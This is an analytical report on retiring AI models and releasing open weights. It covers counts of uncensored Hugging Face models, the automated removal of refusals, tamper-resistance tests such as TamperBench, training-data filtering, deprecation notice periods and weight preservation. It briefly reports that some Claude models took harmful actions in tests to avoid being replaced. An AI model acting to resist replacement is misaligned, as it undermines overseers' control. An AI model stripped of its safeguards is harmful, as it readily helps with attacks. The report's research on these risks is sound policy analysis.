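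Researchers are a reasonable exception to expiry because they need old versions to check earlier findings and test whether a replacement is safer. A developer could keep a retired snapshot available to a few verified teams, with a record of every filter that acted and a ban on offering the model to the public. The risk would be small because ordinary users couldn't use the model and become attached to it.

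## Open-weight models that cannot be withdrawn

When OpenAI shuts down the last GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027, the apps that run on them will lose access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it this way. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using that version as long as they have a computer that can run it, whatever the developer later learns about its dangers.

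### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix flaws in its safeguards, and withdraw the model. It permanently loses all of these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can make more identical copies. The developer can release a safer successor, but nobody has to switch to it. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals while keeping most of its abilities.

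If the developer also offers the model on its own website, the filters there still protect the many people who use the site because it is the easiest option.

### How uncensored models multiply

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the fullest count of uncensored models, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 classed 12,360 of them as related to removing safeguards. Each result is a repository, a page of downloadable files, and a single model may have several.

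| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers | 8,164 |
| Uncensored models merged with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for harmful training | 178 |

There are about 2.4 copies for each original, but they are unevenly spread. One maker's 192 models have roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine each on average, while the other originals average fewer than two, and many probably have none.

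Most people who make uncensored models do not repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts published original uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, using largely automated systems, and one of the three takes requests from the public. Businesses use the same network of developers and repackagers. One company paid a developer to make an uncensored model, and hobbyists then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

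Removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how models work until late 2025, when a free program automated the job. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The program was used to make 54% of new originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month. The remainder still exceeds the earlier 89 a month, so production by other methods seems to have risen too. But since a fifth of the originals include no information about how they were made, the program may also have been used for some of these.

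No single country controls the supply of open-weight models that people modify. The share of the repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed near half since then. If either the United States or China stopped its companies from releasing weights, people could go on modifying the other country's models.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The company classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It considered the rest ambiguous. Most of the projects have a small following. Together they had about 11,600 stars,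 which GitHub users give to projects they like, or an average of seven each.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, some months before the automated program appeared, so the later jump in the supply of models can't have started it. 10a Labs links the growth to a service that lets people install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that service, and 30% of the applications run on one family of models, largely because the service offers it by default. This explanation is plausible, but AI coding tools were making all kinds of software easier to write at the time, and 10a Labs had no comparison group of applications built on ordinary models.

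All these figures depend on a single AI classifier. 10a Labs did not check its decisions against human judgments or measure its error rate. The search covered only public pages on two websites, so it missed private servers and Chinese hosting sites. It also counted repositories, not people, so the 8,164 copies could have a few thousand users or several million.

Download figures only partly fill this gap. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 modified models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of one popular ordinary model. Downloads can outnumber users, because a program may fetch the same model again on every new machine. Lin and colleagues, who studied the use of uncensored models in cybercrime, identified 11,598 such models by tracing how models and training datasets derive from one another. Of these, 25 had more than a million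 downloads each. But the most popular, with over 19 million, is a base model that never had any moderation, so many of the people who downloaded it may have just wanted a model to build on.

### Would takedowns work?

10a Labs argues that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. This is probably true of popular models, but the argument is less convincing for the many originals that have few or no copies.

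The company's own data also suggest that the copiers are a more promising target. If Hugging Face removed the three busiest, about 4,200 of the 8,164 copies would disappear from the site. Downloads are similarly concentrated, with five accounts serving 60.6% of them in Sokhansanj's data. 10a Labs itself calls the copiers the network's "narrowest point".

One of those three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, along with the 936 copies it had published. The company writes that these models persist as copies elsewhere, but it did not test this by counting how many were still available. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms. Taking down the other two-thirds would have left no copy on any of those platforms until somebody uploaded one.

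If a hosting site removed an uncensored model, somebody would often republish it, because the copiers' work is easy to automate and anyone who has saved a model can upload it again under a new name. The developer of the program that automates uncensoring is already making sure that people can still get the program if hosting sites start removing such models, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Banning a copier's account would also remove its ordinary models, which make up most of the more than 26,000 published by one of the three big copiers.

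A takedown aimed at the main copiers would probably reduce casual use for a while, though a determined criminal would find another source. Application makers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install, so even a small inconvenience should deter some of them, much as Reddit's quarantines reduced recruitment.

### What uncensored models agree to do

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. These figures replace the 74.1% and 18.8% in Sokhansanj's preprint of the previous month, which other researchers still quote. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as models five times their size, so an uncensored model doesn't have to be large or expensive to run.

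Compliance rose most on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to design a phishing scam, from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least on requests that invited prejudice. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove safeguards may care less about that kind of refusal.

Sokhansanj's test is good evidence that these models rarely refuse, but weaker evidence of how much damage they can do. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance and did not test whether any of the answers would work. Some of the requests were unsafe only under Chinese rules on matters such as "social stability", so a model that answered them might just be discussing politics.

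Users may not need an uncensored model, because some open-weight models refuse little as released. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests on open models. Counts of uncensored models leave out people who use unmodified models that refuse little.

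Evidence of what individuals do with uncensored models is mostly anecdotal, because nobody can monitor a model on a private computer. WYSU mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives for an attack. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, worries more about models encouraging such a person than about the information they provide. An isolated user might find an enthusiastic collaborator in a model that can no longer refuse. Hunter also thinks uncensored models could serve a legitimate purpose by helping police simulate possible attacks.

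### What developers can do before release

One approach is to make trained refusals harder to remove, but so far it has not worked. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of altering 21 open models, including five versions with added defences. Every model could be made to score at least 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

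They also cite a review of earlier claims about such defences. Inventors often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but the best last only several hundred when other researchers test them. A developer should therefore have outsiders attack a new safeguard before relying on it.

A more promising approach is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so someone who removes the refusals can get it. If the model was never trained on the material, an attacker has to train it themselves, which takes more data, time and skill.

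In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They listed technical terms and searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of their filter discarded every such document, about 8% of the total. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI model, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered data and tried to teach them the missing biology.

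The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best other safeguard the team tested. They performed no worse on unrelated subjects. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that rely on refusals, so their findings are consistent with this result.

The team tested the method on small models, with 6.9 billion weights, and did not try to make them competitive with the best models of that size. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it, and no defence in the study held when someone both retrained the model and supplied the information. The 10,000-step result comes from the method's inventors, so outside testers may find a faster way to defeat the defence.

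Filtering training data works best for specialised facts that few people need. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a model that had never learned that knowledge would be a poor coding assistant. It is hard to imagine a filter that would stop a model from becoming flattering or addictive, since it learns warmth from much of what humans have written.

A developer can also offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. This delay lets outsiders test the model while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. A few weeks may be enough to discover that a model is good at hacking, but not that users become emotionally dependent on it, which can take months.

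### Hosting rules and licences

After a model is released, hosting sites hold most of the power to restrict it. Lin and colleagues write that uncensored models of the kind they studied break Hugging Face's content policy, but that the site acts only when a user reports one. Hugging Face could search for these models itself, as two research teams have done using keywords that makers put in model names. Makers would then choose vaguer names, which would also make the models harder for newcomers to find.

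Some developers make people log in before they can download a model. But Sokhansanj notes that third parties who host copies often don't require this, so anyone who wants to avoid leaving a record can download from them.

Licences can forbid harmful uses, but they matter mainly to people who could be sued. Lin and colleagues found commercial web applications built on open-source uncensored models, and at least 25.5% of those models were being used in breach of their licences. A model's developer could sue an application's owner if it could identify them, but would gain little from suing a hobbyist.

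European law has a similar gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, only people who modify a model significantly take on the duties of its provider. Gomes points out that removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so the most dangerous changes can fail to count as significant. A company that sells a product based on a modified model can still be liable for harm the product causes. Gomes also suggests building controls into the chips that run AI to verify what the chips are used for. That might eventually limit large operations, but it would do little about the computers people already own.

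### How long a closed model's restrictions last

When a developer restricts a closed model, users who want the blocked ability can wait for an open model to catch up. The wait depends on the gap between the best closed and open models, which researchers measure in different ways. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, looks at cybersecurity alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete.

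| Measurement | Ability compared | How far behind open models were |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
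| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag then grows each day until a better open model appears. Raschka found that several earlier open models had been roughly two to six months behind at launch.

If these gaps persist, refusals in a new closed model will delay someone willing to switch to an open-weight model by about two to six months in most fields, and four to seven in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of Epoch AI's cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests, so the hacking range is rough.

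The gap has so far persisted through a big jump in ability. In July, AISI said it could not predict whether open models would match the sudden progress in hacking that two closed models had made that spring. By December, they largely had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest one.

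People who run models at home have to wait longer. The best open models are far too large for a laptop. In 10a Labs' count, 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which ordinary computers can run. An organised group can rent servers instead, and the cost is unlikely to stop it. AISI estimates that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which did not get as far.

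A delay of a few months helps only if someone uses it. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. That makes sense for software, which a company can sometimes fix in a day. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because developing and producing a vaccine usually takes much longer than the delay.

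We can also learn almost nothing from the gap about people who are attached to one model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in July 2024, 71 days behind the closed models, counting from the launch of GPT-4o. People have therefore had an open model of roughly GPT-4o's ability for more than two years, but the campaigners still want GPT-4o.

### The case for open weights

Permanence is also one of the main reasons people want open weights. AISI lists as a benefit that a provider can't change or deprecate the model, so an open model is the most secure form of version pinning. A researcher can repeat an experiment on it years later. Open weights also let a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

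Open models also reach people whom big companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. Gomes argues that most countries cannot train their own advanced models. He cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, nine of which had no specialised AI chips in them. Without open weights, countries that cannot train their own models would depend on foreign companies that could raise prices, change the model or cut off access.

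The developer of the uncensoring program made a more political argument to NPR. He said that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and it supports letting people run and adapt models, but it doesn't show that everyone needs a model that will help build a bomb. However, a model developer that publishes weights for people to run and adapt can't withhold them from those who want that kind of help.

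These benefits are large, and for most open models they probably outweigh the dangers. That changes when a model could give serious help with a mass attack, because one bad user may then do more harm than thousands of good users can offset.

Campaigners want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, so that no company can take the model away again. Publishing them would help attackers little, since better open models are already available, but it would be valuable to researchers, who could test whether the later versions of GPT-4o were as harmful as the lawsuits allege.

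But even an "archival" release would let anyone download and run the weights. Companies could offer GPT-4o without ChatGPT's safeguards to its supporters, and just as easily to lonely teenagers who had never heard of the campaign. Someone would probably soon release an uncensored version. If later research showed that GPT-4o does make vulnerable people dependent or delusional, OpenAI could no longer withdraw it.

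OpenAI can wait for that research and publish the weights afterwards, as long as it keeps them. Waiting is hard on the people who miss the model now, but OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if publishing them turns out to be a mistake.

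## How long to keep an old model running

A company that keeps a model's weights private can choose when to shut the model down and how much warning to give users. So far, warnings have ranged from none to a year. A longer warning gives users more time to adjust, but users also spend longer on the old model, which is a drawback if that model is less safe.

### Notice for API customers

Developers make their firmest promises to the businesses that use their APIs. The table gives the policies of three developers and of Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models on its own schedule.

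| Company | Notice for ordinary models | Notice for previews | A retirement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months (3 for specialised and image models) | As little as 2 weeks | GPT-5: 183 days |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | No separate rule | Claude Haiku 3: 60 days |
| Google | Earliest possible date, published at release | At least 2 weeks | Imagen 4: 63 days |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | At least 30 days | GPT-4o (August 2024 version): 31 March |

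The summary of Google's policy comes from Kim (2026), *When the Model Retires*, a study of how programmers respond to retirements. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* shows how the policy applied to version 002 of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out on 24 September 2024 and had a retirement date exactly one year later. Google can also move its dates. The Imagen 4 figure comes from Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's list of changes.

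OpenAI gave customers using the last two GPT-4o snapshots three months' notice, half the minimum its policy promises for generally available models, and did not explain why. The policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons. But GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini got the same three months, so a concern specific to GPT-4o is an unlikely explanation.

In late 2024, Anthropic offered at least six months' notice before retiring most models, and guaranteed each new model for at least a year from launch. It has since cut the notice to 60 days. It still lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2, a year after that model's release. Customers who build on a new Claude model can therefore expect at least a year of service, but those who build on Claude Haiku 4.5, which passed its date in October 2026, can count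 on only 60 days.

### Notice for ChatGPT users

In its launch announcement *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI promised ChatGPT users "plenty of advance notice" without specifying a number of days. The notice it gives in practice has varied a good deal.

| Model removed from ChatGPT | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 93 days |
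| GPT-4o, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

GPT-4o's users were the most likely to need time to adjust, and OpenAI already knew how they had reacted the first time it removed the model. It still gave them less warning than users of GPT-5, which it removed from ChatGPT on the same day. TechRadar quotes a GPT-4o user who had built creative projects and emotional support routines around the model and found its removal abrupt, without even an optional legacy mode.

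Notice also has to reach people. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *In-product advance notice before model retirement*, Olesia complained that GPT-5.3 had vanished from the menu within hours, with no warning in the app, although OpenAI had shown one before it removed GPT-5.4. Someone signing as AJ replied with a pointer to the release notes and could not confirm that in-app warnings would become standard. Few people read release notes, and OpenAI could easily show a warning inside the conversations that use the model.

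### What programmers do with the time

Kim's study is the best evidence on whether notice works, but it covers only software. Kim searched the public change records of GitHub projects from 2024 to September 2026 for changes that moved a program off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search found 22,555 such changes in 17,703 projects. Of these, 5,139 matched an announced retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned a model that had already shut down. Two coders checked a sample of 300 matches by hand and judged only 62% to be real moves away from the old model, so Kim weighted the results to allow for the false matches.

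An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79 to 84%). The median move came 39 days after that date. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones.

Kim's abstract describes the late movers as programs that had already started failing, but the data don't fully support this. Of the late moves the coders accepted as real, they classed 40% as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault and 14% as tidying up. Some of those projects may have been idle or stopped using the model earlier. On these figures, emergency repairs after a shutdown make up about a third of all moves.

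Some of the failures were hard to notice. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to every picture after its model was shut down. Other programs turned the error into an apologetic chat message. In a companion app, someone in distress could get that message instead of a reply.

These customers rarely switched to a competitor when a model was retired. Of the changes that named a new model, only 8% were switches to a different provider, while another 16% added a second provider and kept the first. Most of the rest were moves to a newer model from the same company. With software businesses, it is therefore probably easy to stay under the break-even share, though Kim did not examine whether the rival models were less safe.

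Most customers follow the developer to a newer model, so the developer's choice of replacement matters a great deal. GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends for GPT-4o, did much worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's test of emotional reliance among teenagers. OpenAI has not published a GPT-4o score on that test, so Luna may still be an improvement on GPT-4o. A company that runs a companion app should check whether it is before switching.

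Kim found no sign that projects learned to switch models earlier. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes were late both the first time and afterwards. The sample is too small to rule out an improvement or a decline of up to 13 percentage points. After the first retirement, fixes did come sooner, at a median of 22 days after shutdown instead of 45.

### Does longer notice help?

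In Kim's main comparison, 89% of moves were late after Anthropic's short notices, compared with 13% after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API, which was a set of tools for building chatbots, not a model. Kim also used a regression to estimate how the odds of a late move (the number of late moves for each one made in time) change with the length of notice. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of notice was between −1.36 and −1.52, so doubling the notice cuts the odds by about 61 to 65%.

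When nearly all customers move late, cutting the odds of moving late reduces the share who do so by a smaller proportion. If 89% of customers move late after 60 days' notice, the odds are about 8 to 1. With 120 days' notice, the odds fall to about 3 to 1, but roughly 75% still move late. By the same formula, a full year's notice would reduce the share to between 34% and 41%.

The actual figure for the Assistants API was far lower than that, which suggests that something besides the length of notice affected it. Customers had more reason to plan because leaving it meant rewriting their programs, whereas changing models often means just editing a name. The results for the individual retirements, pooled here by length of notice and not corrected for false matches, show how much depends on this one case.

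| Notice | What the company retired | Changes | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 76 days | Five groups of Anthropic models | 1,703 | 86% |
| 114 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 98% |
| 179 to 234 days | Five groups of OpenAI models | 369 | 78% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 217 | 14% |

The share of late moves was only eight points lower with six or more months' notice than with about two. That gap may reflect a difference between the two companies' customers, because Anthropic gave all the short notices and OpenAI all the long ones. The link between notice and lateness across the 13 retirements Kim compared could also have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

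Whether a shutdown date is firm may matter, as well as how far away it is. In early March 2026 Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. From February to July, programmers made a steady 23 to 29 changes a week to move off the model, with no rush before either date and no wave of repairs afterwards. In the week after three of Anthropic's firm shutdowns, fixes rose to 25 times their usual level. Programmers may not have hurried to leave Gemini because they expected the date to move, or Google may have switched the model off gradually. Kim cannot tell which explanation is right.

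We also can't learn much from these results about the people who talk to a chatbot. The median fix for a simple program added six lines of code, but someone who is losing a companion has no such fix. They might use a longer notice period to say goodbye, look for a replacement or organise a protest.

### The cost of waiting

Giving notice before retiring an old model exposes people to it for longer, and Kim's results suggest that many apps will keep using it until the last day. The delay is worthwhile only if it keeps enough people away from something worse.

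Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people use an old model that causes 10 units of harm per user per year. The new model causes 4 units, and the available substitute causes 25. Each month a user spends on the old model instead of the new one adds 0.5 units of harm, and each month on the substitute adds 1.75. Assume also that fewer people leave for the substitute when they have had time to prepare. The table shows the extra harm over the two years after the announcement, first for this old model and then for one with a serious fault that raises its harm to 40 units per user per year.

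| Notice | Users who leave for the substitute | Extra harm, ordinary old model | Extra harm, seriously faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| 2 months | 12% | 5,620 | 10,620 |
| 6 months | 8% | 5,520 | 20,520 |
| 12 months | 7% | 7,470 | 37,470 |

Keeping an ordinary old model running for two months or six months works about equally well, and both are better than removing it abruptly or keeping it for a full year. If the old model is faulty, each month of delay in removing it makes the outcome worse.

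The result in this example depends mostly on the column of leavers, which nobody has measured for any AI model. If 12% of users left regardless of how much notice they got, immediate removal would be best for the ordinary model too, at 5,040 units. A developer that delays a retirement on safety grounds is therefore assuming that notice changes where people go. It could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different amounts of notice and later asking them what they were using.

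The example also leaves out broken software and grief, which are good reasons to give users notice before retiring a model, even when the notice does nothing for safety. Six months seems reasonable for a model with no known serious fault. If a model makes some users dependent, a shorter period with more help would probably be better.

### Ways to end access

Abrupt removal ends exposure at once, but it gives nobody time to prepare. Purdue's unannounced switch to the new OxyContin tablet caught treatment clinics off guard in the same way. Abrupt removal suits a model that people have barely begun to use. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Few people could have come to rely on that version, and the previous one was available to replace it.

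A phased removal moves most users to the new model first and the most reluctant last. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it made the new model the default and kept GPT-5 in a menu for three months so that paying subscribers could compare the two. This is easier for people who only need time to adjust. But the most dependent users will probably stay with the old model until the end, so a phased removal may do little for them unless the developer also offers support.

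Developers can also close an old model to new customers before retiring it, so that fewer people come to rely on it. Microsoft closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and retires it at 18 months. Google has restricted new projects' access to some older models. Anthropic's 2024 policy closed models to new customers when they were deprecated, but its current policy only describes deprecated models as no longer recommended. OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning in a similar way. It first turned away organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, then those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and in January 2027 it will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from the remaining customers.

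In the invented example, suppose 50 more people began using the ordinary old model at the start of each month of a six-month notice period. They would add 525 units of harm by the end of it, and some would have grown attached to a model that was about to disappear. Closing the model to new users avoids both problems and takes nothing away from existing users. The nearest precedents are Reddit's quarantines and Luka's handling of Replika.

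But Microsoft's rule about new customers applies to the company that holds the subscription, so an existing companion app could keep signing up new users for a deprecated model. The rule would protect more of them if it also barred such apps from offering the model to new accounts.

Microsoft also replaces retired models automatically for many of its customers. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. The apps kept working, and their users got the newer model's trained safeguards even if the app's maker had done nothing. The new model may behave in ways the maker has not tested, so Microsoft lets customers turn the upgrade off, but their apps then stop working when the old model is retired. Automatic upgrades are a sensible default, given how many programmers in Kim's study moved late.

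Exceptions can undo much of this. Microsoft plans to keep running customers' fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 GPT-4o until 1 October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI shuts down the original.

A serious safety fault justifies removing a model sooner, and both OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to do so. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to give as much notice "as reasonably possible" in such cases. Neither company says how serious a fault has to be. Without a stated threshold, a developer can delay an expensive shutdown by calling the evidence uncertain, or use safety as an excuse to drop a model that costs too much to run. A filter or a temporary switch to another model can reduce some dangers while the developer investigates.

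### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act affects the withdrawal of models mainly through Article 93, which lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since August 2026. The Act does not require a company to give a minimum period of notice when it chooses to retire a model, or to keep an old model running for people who like it.

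European consumer law is more useful to a disappointed subscriber. The 2019 directive on digital content and services requires a trader to tell consumers reasonably in advance about a change that makes a service significantly worse, and lets them end the contract. Losing one model out of several may or may not count as such a change. Even if it does, the usual remedy would be to cancel the subscription, which does not bring the model back.

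### Keeping the weights

Companies can also make retirement less final. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers lose the chance to study it. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. The last and most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

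Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with running the model for the public. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A model with few users therefore costs a lot per user to keep available.

Preserving a retired model's weights probably does little to reduce demand for the model, because users still can't talk to it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic's promise for going further than other AI labs, but wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models. Preserving the weights does let a company reverse a mistaken retirement, and it would meet the GPT-4o coalition's most modest request. The promise's main weakness is that it lasts only as long as the company does.

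Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were broadly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a trial support page for people changing models. The page may help some of them, but Anthropic has not reported any results.

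### Keeping one model available

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that all paying subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app, and that API customers can apply for access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it, and described it as its most aligned model at its release in March 2024. The company has not promised the same access to other models. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for its essays, after the model's answers in a retirement interview expressed an interest in sharing its reflections.

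Keeping an old model available meets the demand for it but does not reduce that demand. Subscribers who want Opus 3 do not need to look for a copy elsewhere, and Anthropic can still add filters or end access if it finds a problem. But new subscribers can use the model too, so more people can become attached to it. Anthropic has not said how many people use Opus 3, or whether keeping it available stopped anyone from leaving for another service.

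This arrangement works well for a well-loved model with no serious known fault. It would be harder to defend for GPT-4o, because the people who chose to stay would be those most likely to depend on it. OpenAI could try it by limiting access to existing GPT-4o users, keeping ChatGPT's protections on and setting a date to review the results.

### Tone controls and chat histories

OpenAI has responded to people who miss GPT-4o mainly by making newer models more adjustable. With GPT-5.1, users could choose from eight styles, including "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky", and OpenAI began testing separate controls for warmth, conciseness and emoji use.

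These controls may satisfy someone who mostly wanted a warmer tone, but the evidence that they replaced GPT-4o is weak. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, it pointed out that the vast majority of use had shifted to GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 was the newer model, and people tend to stay with whatever an app offers first. A better measure would be how many regular GPT-4o users chose a warm style and were still happy with it a few months later. OpenAI could find this out from its own records and a short survey. It should also check whether the warmest settings increase emotional reliance, since GPT-5.1 scored slightly worse on that than the model before it.

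Preserving chat histories also helps. After the February retirement, OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models, so people kept their records and could continue where they had stopped. That may be most of what someone with a long creative project needs, but someone attached to a companion may find that the replies no longer sound like the companion they knew.

Exporting a chat history gives people a copy that no company can take away. It may comfort those who want a keepsake, but it also makes it easier to switch services. Wu cites Engels (2016), who argued that people can become locked into a service when they cannot take their data with them. A user could give an exported history to a rival's model and ask it to imitate the old companion, as some people tried to do after Soulmate closed. Little is lost if the rival has good safeguards, but if it has none, the export has made a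 dangerous substitute more attractive, and the new service also holds years of private conversations. No study seems to have measured how often either happens. People should still be able to take their conversations with them, and a developer could include advice with the export on choosing another service and finding human support.
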